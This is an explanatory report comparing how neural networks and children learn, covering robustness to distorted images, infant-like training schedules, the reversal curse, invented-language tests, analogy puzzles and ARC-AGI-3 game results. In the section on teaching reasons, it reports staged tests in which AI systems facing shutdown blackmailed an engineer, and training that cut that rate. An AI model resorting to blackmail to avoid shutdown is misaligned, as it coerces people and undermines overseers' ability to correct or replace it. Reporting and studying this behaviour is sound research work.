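But even with unlimited time, people in these experiments see only one still picture. In real life, someone puzzled by a box in a traffic circle can watch to see if it moves, walk round it, or lift it up. People rely on such checks all the time when something looks odd, but none of these tests measures that ability.

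### Same score, different mistakes

A model can match people's accuracy while using quite different clues. Li and colleagues found that agreement between people's mistakes and the models', measured by κ, ranged from about 0 to 0.4. They suspect that some models did well partly by using the background. Huber and colleagues found that, on noisy pictures, young children's mistakes were much more like adults' than networks' mistakes were. κ averaged 0.36 between people of different ages and only 0.13 between people and networks.

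Comparisons between people and image-recognition systems depend on how hard the pictures are. If the pictures are too easy, there are hardly any mistakes to compare, and if they are too hard, the answers are just guesses. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts 65 combinations of distortion type and strength by how much each one lowered human accuracy.

They converted each accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out scores close to 100%. They then subtracted the average for ordinary pictures from the average for distorted ones and divided the result by the standard deviation for ordinary pictures. On ordinary pictures the average was about 2.14, equivalent to 89% accuracy, and the standard deviation was about 0.28. A distortion that cut accuracy to 70% would score about −4.6.

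The pictures fell into four groups by score, from those that people found almost as easy as ordinary ones to those on which they could only guess. Xu and colleagues left out the last group and compared people with 31 models on the middle two, which they call near-OOD and far-OOD. These labels are a little misleading because the score measures difficulty, not unfamiliarity, and a street in thick fog is hard to make out even for someone who sees it every winter.

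All the models agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. Models trained on pictures with captions did best overall. Convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches, made mistakes fairly similar to people's on moderately difficult pictures but not on very difficult ones. Under heavy blur or noise, their agreement with people (κ) fell almost to zero. Vision transformers, which can compare distant patches directly, were less like people on the moderately difficult pictures and more like them on the very difficult ones.

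These differences may be due as much to training data as to design. Nearly all the convolutional networks and transformers were trained on ImageNet alone, while the captioned-picture models were trained on far larger collections. The 31 models didn't include any of the general-purpose systems released in 2025 or 2026, which may make different mistakes.

Mistakes unlike a person's matter because they are hard to anticipate. An engineer who finds all of a camera's pictures easy can't assume that the network will too. But such mistakes can be useful when a person and a machine work together. If a sentry and a detector each missed 20% of intruders and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% of intruders would get past both. If their mistakes overlapped with a κ of 0.5, 12% would.

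### Training a network on a baby's view

Newborns' vision is blurry, with little contrast or colour, and improves over several years. Networks are usually trained on sharp, colourful photographs from the start. In 2025, two groups asked whether this difference helps explain why networks are less robust than people.

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) turned decades of eyesight measurements into a training schedule. In the main version, each pass through the training pictures stood for two months of life, from birth to age 25. The pictures gradually became sharper and more colourful, and fainter details began to appear. All the tests started from full-quality pictures.

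The schedule made ResNet-50 rely much more on shape. On pictures like the cat with elephant skin, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs chose the shape 34% of the time. With the strongest schedule, it did so 90% of the time, slightly more than Huber and colleagues found in children aged four to six. A milder schedule raised the figure to 70% and also improved accuracy on ordinary photographs from 63% to 65%. The main version reached 83%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about four points.

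It also became more robust. On the most heavily damaged pictures, it was right about twice as often as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as often when picture quality was poor. The improvement on blur is less impressive because the network had trained on blurred pictures. But its training schedule contained no added noise or snow, so the improvements on those look like generalisation.

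Lu and colleagues also trained a network on the same kinds of picture with the stages shuffled. It relied less on shape than the network trained in developmental order. When they tested each change separately, contrast development had the largest effect, raising the share of shape choices to 73%. Blur alone raised it to only 41%.

A harder test used scenes whose parts were arranged to form a hidden shape. The network with the strongest schedule identified 36% of the shapes, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 15% for GPT-4o and 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A network trained on repainted photographs, the earlier remedy for relying on texture, identified only 14%. Evidently, a network can favor shape over texture and still fail to pick out a shape in a scene. People find these hidden shapes easy, so 36% is still a poor score.

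Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, trained networks without labels on pictures that went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp. The training also encouraged the networks to represent neighbouring video frames in similar ways, which fits a long-standing theory that toddlers learn to recognise objects because an object stays the same from moment to moment while its image on the eye keeps changing.

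The order of the stages mattered here too. Cai and colleagues scored each network's errors on damaged pictures relative to a reference, so lower is better. With the colour schedule alone, the score was 84.8% in the natural order, 87.3% with the stages shuffled and 94.1% with them reversed. A network that saw full colour throughout scored 90.8%. Combining all three ingredients lowered the score to 72.0%.

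Researchers trained networks on about 35,000 frames from a head camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months. A network given an infant-like start before ordinary training recognised 63% of objects in the child's surroundings, compared with 55% for a network given ordinary training throughout. It also coped better with damaged pictures. But it did slightly worse on clean ImageNet photographs and much worse on silhouettes, scoring 41% against the other network's 54%. The silhouette test had only three categories, so guessing would give 33%. With a different learning method and network design, the infant-like start improved the silhouette score.

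Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* describes a related result with video from cameras worn by infants. What infants see changes slowly at first and faster as they get older, and networks trained on the videos from youngest to oldest became better at recognising things later.

Lu's and Cai's groups trained their networks on at most about 1.5 million pictures. A network trained on billions may already have learned much of what it would learn from the infant-like sequence, and neither group tested whether starting with blurred, grey pictures would still help such a network.

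## Can a trained model pick up something new from one example?

A strong image recogniser needed many thousands of distorted photographs to adapt to new kinds of distortion. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can sometimes pick up a new word or fact from a single sentence. How well it can use the fact afterwards depends a good deal on how it is given the sentence.

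These models start with pretraining, a long stage in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. After that, people can give a model something new in two main ways. One is in-context learning, which means putting the new information in the model's input, next to the question. The weights don't change, so the model adapts only while the information is in its input. The other is fine-tuning, in which engineers change the weights by training the model further on examples of the new material.

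### One invented fact, learned twice

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) uses made-up facts that no model could have seen before, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". If a user types this sentence and then asks which of the two is safer, the model will probably answer "glon". It can refer back to every word of the input as it works out its answer. It has also had plenty of practice, since pretraining text is full of passages in which someone states a fact and then draws a conclusion from it. The model keeps no information about either animal after the conversation ends.

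In fine-tuning, a training program gives the model the words "femp are more dangerous than" and adjusts the weights so that "glon" becomes a more probable next word. It does this many times, perhaps with different opening phrases. The model can then finish the sentence even when the full sentence isn't in its input. But the answer to a question that starts with "glon" is "femp", and no training step made "femp" more probable after "glon".

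Lampinen and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 100 comparisons of this kind, each with ten different openings. They then checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "glon are less dangerous than femp" than to "glon are more dangerous than femp". It did noticeably better with the comparisons in its input than after fine-tuning on them.

In-context learning can look much like a preschooler picking up a colour word from one passing remark. The model and the child both need very little new experience, but the comparison leaves out the great deal of earlier experience they have both had. Fine-tuning looks more like the training of the Marines' detector, which apparently learned little beyond what it needed to handle its examples.

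### The reversal curse

In the best-known demonstration, *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about imaginary celebrities such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. They wrote each fact in 30 different ways, always putting the description before the name for some celebrities and the name first for others.

When the description had come first in training, the model could name the right person from a newly worded description 96.7% of the time, but could give the description of a named person only 0.1% of the time. For people whose name had come first, it scored 50.0% in the order it had learned and 0% in reverse. In that reverse test, it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one from the list. Berglund and colleagues tried other models, more data, and extra celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, but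 none of it helped. However, models could easily reverse a fact that was in their input.

A little probability makes the failure look stranger. Call the name *a* and the description *b*. Sentences that begin with the name teach the model P(b | a), the probability of the description given the name. Bayes' rule gives the reverse:

P(a | b) = P(b | a) × P(a) / P(b)

Say there are 30 equally likely celebrities, and only Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. If a is the name Hawthorne and b is the description "composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", then P(b | a) is 1 and P(a) and P(b) are both 1/30, so by Bayes' rule P(a | b) is also 1. The answer follows from what the model has learned, but working it out this way means checking each name, and nothing in ordinary next-word training makes a model do that before it answers.

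Berglund and colleagues also found signs of the problem with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents' names, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in the training text, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid disclosing information about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues leave open whether people have some version of the curse. They probably do, since reciting the alphabet backwards is much harder than reciting it forwards, but someone who learns who composed a piece can usually name the composer when given the piece and the piece when given the composer.

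### Facts that a model has but can't use

Lampinen and colleagues repeated the celebrity test with Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing the two ways of learning on the same facts. The model reversed the facts almost perfectly when all of them were in its input. After fine-tuning on them, it was almost never right, because it always chose a name that had appeared as an answer in training.

They also built a larger test from real facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects, replacing the real words with nonsense ones. Given that gruds are abmes (dogs are mammals) and that abmes are rony (warm-blooded), the model might have to infer that gruds are rony. In-context learning again did better overall, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning did better than chance even at reversals, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. Neither method did well when the only fact the model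 was given about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

Fine-tuning worked much better when the researchers first gave a model the facts in its input, had it write out what followed from them, and added these conclusions to the training examples. In many cases, fine-tuning then beat in-context learning. So the weights can store the conclusions, but the training data has to state them. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model family, and they suspect that nonsense words made it somewhat harder for the model to reason over a long input.

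*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same research group, treats the reversal curse as part of a broader weakness. Its title comes from old experiments with rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they came across in a maze. When experimenters put them back in the maze hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right places, which showed that they had learned where the food and water were before they needed either.

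To see whether neural networks do this, Lampinen and colleagues trained small models on invented codes that each paired 40 symbols with replacements. The models saw the complete definition of every code, along with messages written in it, but for some codes the messages never used certain symbols. A trained model could recite these codes in full, and it could encode a message containing those symbols if the definition was in its input. Without the definition in its input, it almost always failed to combine these two abilities to encode the message.

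Agents that moved around mazes had similar trouble. Each maze held 20 objects, and the agents were trained to find 15 of them. They were much worse at finding the other five, although they had passed those many times.

Lampinen and colleagues tried giving models a kind of memory. They stored past examples and put a relevant one back into the model's input when it faced a new task. This nearly solved the codes and a set of simple reversals, and it helped in the mazes, though agents still often failed to reach the unpractised objects. The researchers chose the relevant example themselves, whereas a working system would have to choose its own. The models also needed practice in using the information in their input. If no training example had contained both a fact and its reversal, putting the stored fact back into the input raised the score on new reversals to only about 12%.

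That last result suggests that in-context learning is itself a skill that networks get from the right kind of training. Lampinen suggested some years earlier, in the essay *Flexibility in Neural Network Models*, that people also need practice to learn efficiently, and that education supplies much of it. But children do seem good at using facts they picked up for no particular purpose. A girl who has only known cardboard boxes as things that parcels come in has to use what she knows about them in a new way to suspect that her brother is in one.

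### Do newer models still have the curse?

The reversal curse has become mild for ordinary facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, the newest from late 2025, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked which facts each model had stored by giving it the original passage up to the missing word. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the passage and 74% when the question reversed that order. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, the gap shrank from nine points to two.

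Reversed questions were also no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a model has usually stored the link in both directions and only has trouble recalling the answer. That may overstate what the learning method can do. Wikipedia facts often appear elsewhere on the web, and some of those pages will state them in the reverse order, so the models may have seen both orders in training.

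A cleaner test needs facts that are new to the model. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on imaginary celebrities like those in the 2023 experiment. Plain fine-tuning still failed completely on reversals, even with 16 attempts at each question. The researchers then trained the model to reason about what it remembered, and it carried out a slow version of the search that Bayes' rule calls for. Asked who swam with the Kraken, it would bring up one name after another, recall what each person was known for, and stop when it found a match.

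This worked some of the time. The model couldn't check names it failed to recall, and it sometimes misjudged the ones it did recall, so it scored well below what it achieved when the facts were in its input. It did much better on questions it could answer by combining two facts, as with the warm-blooded gruds, and on some of these it did almost as well as with in-context learning.

The habit of reasoning also carried over to a second set of invented facts, which the model had not practiced reasoning about. When the researchers instead added written-out conclusions to the training examples for the first set, the model got no better at the second. This is good evidence that a model can learn a general way of using its knowledge as well as particular conclusions.

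Engineers can also train a model on the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' ability to reverse facts. But when Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined several such fixes, they found that each worked only if training made the model predict the item that would otherwise always come first. The networks' internal features suggested that they stored the two directions separately. If so, the fix resembles adding somersaults to the detector's training frames. It would cover the missing case without teaching the network that a fact can be reversed.

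### Practice with invented languages

A person who learns a new verb can immediately use it in combinations nobody has shown them. ICREA's *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?* gives the example of "to tiktok". Anyone who knows the word "twice" and has just learned the verb will understand "to tiktok twice". The cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack this ability to combine known parts systematically in new ways.

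Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, set out to show that an ordinary network can acquire it with the right training. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. A program makes up a tiny language. In one such language, "wif" might mean a green circle, "lug" a blue circle, and "fep" an instruction to repeat the circle before it three times.
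2. The network receives a few worked examples in its input, such as "wif" with one green circle, "lug" with one blue circle, and "wif fep" with three green circles.
3. It also receives a new instruction, "lug fep", and training adjusts its weights towards the right answer, three blue circles.
4. The program discards this language and makes up another, in which "fep" might be a colour and "lug" might mean swapping two circles round.
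5. After a great many languages, the researchers freeze the weights and test the network on a language it has never seen, with worked examples in the input.

Memorising that "fep" means "three times" is useless here, because the meaning soon changes. The network therefore learns a method for working out meanings from examples and combining them, which stays useful from one language to the next. This is a particular kind of in-context learning, and Lake and Baroni call the approach meta-learning for compositionality.

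In the main test, people got about 81% of the new instructions exactly right, and the network got about 82%. The network also made mistakes like people's, such as giving one circle for each word. This resemblance is less impressive than the score because Lake and Baroni had included some typical human mistakes in the training answers. Of the seven models they compared, those that followed explicit rules were perfectly systematic but too rigid to behave like people, while networks with ordinary training were flexible but unsystematic.

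The obvious objection is that the training supplied the kind of variety that the test measured. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. Within each language, the network has to handle combinations that the examples don't contain. It also has to handle a new language, but that is a familiar situation because the test language comes from the same source as the training languages. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) argues that the procedure is a kind of pretraining on one large task. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reports that the trained network still gets several simple combinations wrong.

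People have had relevant practice too. Children extend new names by shape, for example, at least partly because of names they have already learned. If relevant practice disqualifies the network, it should count against the child as well. But the practice differs a lot in amount and in how closely it resembles the test. The people in the experiment had spent their lives speaking real languages and had probably never translated nonsense words into coloured circles, while the network had done nothing else. Nearly equal scores on this test are therefore weak evidence of how either would do on a quite different sort of puzzle.

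The experiment answers the strongest form of Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim, since a standard network with no built-in grammar learned to combine new words systematically. The same training method can work beyond language, and *Compositional-ARC* (2025) uses it to train networks on puzzles that involve combining changes to shapes on a grid. In each case, though, engineers had to decide in advance which kind of novelty the networks would practise.

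### Analogies for eight-year-olds

Analogy puzzles let researchers give children and language models nearly the same task. In one puzzle, "abc" changes to "abd", and the solver has to change "ijk" in the same way. Most people answer "ijl" because they see that the last letter moves forward by one.

An early experiment found that GPT-3 solved letter-string puzzles better than college students. But Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that GPT models solved about 60% of the puzzles that used the ordinary alphabet, somewhat fewer than the adults they tested. The models had great difficulty when symbols in an invented order replaced the letters, while people coped well.

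*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) tested eight-year-olds, adults and models on analogy puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of arbitrary symbols. The Greek alphabet was meant to be a small step from the Latin one, and the symbols were a bigger step. The children and adults easily transferred their skill to the unfamiliar alphabets, but the models didn't. The Greek results are especially informative because the models' pretraining data certainly included the Greek alphabet, which most of the children probably hadn't seen.

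Still, part of the difficulty may not come from analogy. Finding the symbol that follows a given one in an unfamiliar list requires locating that symbol and moving one place along, and a model could infer the rule correctly but still make a mistake finding the position. A child with the list on paper can keep track by running a finger along it.

*KiVA* (2024) used pictures of toys and household objects instead of letters. An object changes in colour, size, number or orientation, and the solver has to apply the same change to a different object. Three-year-olds can solve some of these problems. The models, which included GPT-4V and o1, could often tell what had changed, but they were worse than children and adults at saying how it had changed and at applying the rule to a new object. The models had more trouble with number and rotation than with colour and size.

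Both findings are now two years old and concern models that their makers have since replaced several times. GPT-6 Sol can follow a hidden ball through 50 swaps, which probably no 2024 model could do, so we can't assume that the 2026 models still do worse than eight-year-olds on the Greek-letter puzzles. Finding out would require running the same puzzles again, preferably with new symbols, because the published versions may now be in the training text.

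### Teaching the reasons

Companies also have to choose between adding cases and teaching something more general when they try to make their models behave well. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tests its models in staged scenarios that tempt them to misbehave. In one, an AI system with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models responded with blackmail.

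*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop this. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented temptations much like those in the test, with the AI doing the right thing every time. Across three kinds of test, the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

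Training on three million tokens of ethical advice had the same effect as training on about 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI itself was tempted. In the advice examples, a person with an ethical problem asked the AI for advice and received a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. The AI faced no temptation and took no action itself.

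The more important difference appeared in a broader automated audit of situations that the training hadn't imitated. Training on temptations improved the score on temptations but not on the audit, where the model trained on giving advice did best overall. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on invented temptations, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such temptations.

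The experiments differed in more than the reasons, so they don't show that reasons generalise and examples don't. Claude produced the advice by rewriting the first draft of each answer with the relevant part of the constitution at hand. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no special training. Those first drafts presumably contained reasons too, so the quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered a great deal.

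Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably. None of this material was specifically about blackmail, but training on a large collection of it cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, they added descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations. The tools were useless for the tasks, but the model improved faster on the temptations. This fits the finding from image recognition that varied examples help more than additional examples of the same kind.

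A related experiment suggests why explanations might help. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the values behind good behaviour, then gave both the same fine-tuning on examples of that behaviour. The models learned different values. Examples of good behaviour can fit more than one set of values, just as the detector's training frames could fit more than one rule, and the documents seem to have influenced which set each model learned.

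OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Researchers trained a model on documents about AI systems that behaved either well or badly. Documents about badly behaved systems made the model behave worse in situations close to those described, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. The choice of documents made little difference in more realistic conversations and tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through later training, but that training was itself aimed at harmless behaviour, which made it a much easier test.

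Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat for reward in training that encourages it, and they can't rule out that Claude would act harmfully in situations their tests don't cover.

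## Can AI now work out unfamiliar games as fast as people?

In the experiments on new words and facts, somebody gave the model the information it had to learn. A child with an unfamiliar toy has to find it herself by pressing and pulling things to see what happens. The best-known test of this ability in machines is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games that come without instructions. In March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1% on it. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, although it did much worse when it couldn't carry its reasoning from one move to the next.

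### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, that general intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how good it already is at particular tasks. By this standard, a program that beats everyone at Go after millions of practice games is very skilled but may not be very intelligent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, applies the same idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the games, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

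In Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then applies it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its rules involve several steps and people need about five minutes. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

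ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games instead of still puzzles. To keep outside knowledge from deciding the result, the designers built the games only on very basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that one thing can be inside another, and that some things act on purpose. Ten-month-olds who infer that an unseen person threw a beanbag seem to have some of these ideas. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things, and they never use green to mean "go".

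### A game with no instructions

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The foundation gives a model the list of available actions and tells it little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win. Unlike the XLand agents, the player has to discover even what counts as winning.

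In a game labelled cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to copy a pattern in the top left corner by turning and dipping the container in the right order. A new player sees only coloured squares, and nothing shows that one group of them is a tool and another is a target.

Every game has at least six levels. Players sometimes get through the first by luck, but later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. The designers' rule was that random play shouldn't solve a level more than once in 10,000 tries, with some leniency for the first.

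To set a human standard, the foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, who received the same information as the models and had one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. It published 25 of these and held back the other 110, which are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

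### How the score works

For each level it completes, a model earns credit according to how its number of actions compares with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. In the official tests, though, the foundation saves money by ending the attempt at five times the baseline, which is 50 actions here, and the model scores nothing for that level. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them.

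Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the last level has six times the weight of the first, which contributes 1/21 of the total.

Without a cap, a model that finished a 20-action level in two actions would score 10,000% on it and could make up for failures on other levels. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, but its printed formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132%. Either way, the extra credit can only offset slow play on other levels, because a game's total can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model completed.

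Squaring makes a weak player look weaker. A model that finished the first level of every six-level game, with three times as many actions as a person, would score about 0.5%. Without squaring, it would score about 1.6%. Both scores reflect little ability, since the model would have finished only the introductory level of each game. Squaring matters more in the middle of the scale, where a score of 30% could mean that a model finished every game with 1.8 times as many actions as a person, or that it matched people's efficiency in fewer than a third of the games and failed the rest.

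The choice of human baseline affects strong players most. At first, the foundation compared models with the second-best human player on each level. But in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put that standard out of reach, however well someone played afterwards. In April 2026, the foundation switched to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player took 30, a model that also took 30 would have earned 44% under the old rule and would earn 100% under the new one. At the time, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

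The median covers only people who completed the level, so it is a higher standard than the typical performance of everyone who tried. On the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one, not that most people did. Only two of the 14 people who tried the game bp35 finished it.

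ARC Prize's figures suggest that people do not reliably score above 90%, contrary to what Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. For five public games that exactly ten people tried, ARC Prize lists how many levels each player completed. Even with full marks for every level they completed, the players would have averaged about 67%. Five games are a small sample, but the private games are harder, so an average person would probably not do better on them.

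### Stuck below 1%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%, and the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. Yet in a preview competition the previous summer, a small network had scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mainly by learning which actions changed the picture and then trying many of them. So a system could make some early progress by informed trial and error, without much understanding of the games.

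An early experiment suggested that the models struggled partly because of their harness, the software that passes a model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tried them on the full public set. A harness from Duke University let the model write code to search the record of its past moves. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of the game tr87, but in bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it.

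In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the foundation concludes that success on games a harness's builders have seen doesn't carry over to new ones. These two results are weak evidence for that, because neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with. They show that the same software can greatly improve a model's play in one unfamiliar game and not help at all in another. Difficulty may be part of the reason, since six of 12 people finished tr87, a much higher rate than for bp35.

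The models' reasoning gives a better idea of what went wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models, which officially scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize used AI coding tools to compare the reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and people then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the official test, so the analysis relies on a separate run that asked for fuller explanations.

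Most often, the models identified what an action did without working out what it was for. By its sixth move in cd82, Opus had worked out that one key turned the container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan for copying the pattern.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Pong and CoinRun. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted moves trying to play it that way. People draw on old games too, but the models often kept using the comparison after it stopped helping.

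Sometimes a model finished a level despite misunderstanding the rules. In ka59, Opus falsely believed that a click teleported its character, but acting on that belief was still enough to complete the first level in 37 moves. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them. The detector's training frames created a similar problem, because a right rule and a wrong one both fitted all of them.

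People didn't find ka59 easy either. Of the ten who tried it, three completed no levels, two got no further than the first, and three finished the game. In spring 2026, none of the models played like the successful people, who evidently dropped their wrong ideas in time.

### Six months of progress

Scores then rose very quickly. The table shows results under the standard harness, which keeps only the notes a model writes, and under harnesses that also keep its hidden reasoning and summarise the earlier part of a long game.

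| Time in 2026 | Model | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Summer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

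When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Alberto noted that if the trend continued, models would reach the top of the scale by the end of the year. He was right, at least about models that could keep their reasoning. Faisal reports the December results, which the foundation released on the 4th.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides the most direct comparison with people. With its reasoning preserved and set to its highest effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level. Once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people even after they began finishing games.

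Astra's notes suggest that it avoided the earlier models' most common mistake by developing a compact shorthand for each game, which recorded where objects were, what each control did and which changes it had to make in what order. In one game, it listed the lengths of several coloured bars and then the order in which to extend or shorten them. Opus 5 had already begun to translate games into algebra in the summer, according to *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* in The Decoder.

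### Does the credit belong to the model or the harness?

Changing the harness while keeping the same model moved Astra's best score by 37 points. Constantin (2026) gives the sceptical reading in the title, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

The dispute had begun over GPT-5.6 Sol. The official test discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to start again from its notes. OpenAI ran it with two general settings of its own service, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. OpenAI presumably used the public games, since the foundation holds back the others. The public games are easier, so the increase probably overstates the effect of the settings.

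In his reply, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted harnesses consisting of general settings that a company offers to all its customers and didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

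The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, because they all play under the same conditions, but worse for comparing them with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. A person playing under the standard rules would have to rely on written notes for everything she wanted to remember. She might well score lower too, though nobody seems to have tested this. The foundation responds that a true AGI should be able to manage under these rules.

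Preserving a model's reasoning also can't explain the whole rise. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help in OpenAI's test and scored 38.3%, while Astra scored 99.9% on games that were probably harder. Under the notes-only rules, the best official score rose from 0.50% in March to 81.2% in December. If an average person would score no more than about 67%, then 81.2% is better than most people would do.

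With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2% under the standard harness and 96.7% under the better one. There should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain probably came from keeping more of the game's history. Under the standard harness, Astra also did worse with a little reasoning (17.5%) than with none, perhaps because with reasoning off it reasoned more in its visible replies, which that harness carries forward.

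### Practice on similar games

A model could also do well because its maker had trained it on many games of the same kind. The foundation believes something like this happened with its first two tests. A company can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, have it solve them, check the answers automatically, and train it on the successful reasoning. If the company repeats this millions of times, few new puzzles will differ much from those the model has practised.

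The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives evidence that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had seen a good deal of ARC-AGI material. The puzzles encode colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, though the foundation hadn't mentioned ARC-AGI or told it which number meant which colour. This doesn't show how much the material helped the model.

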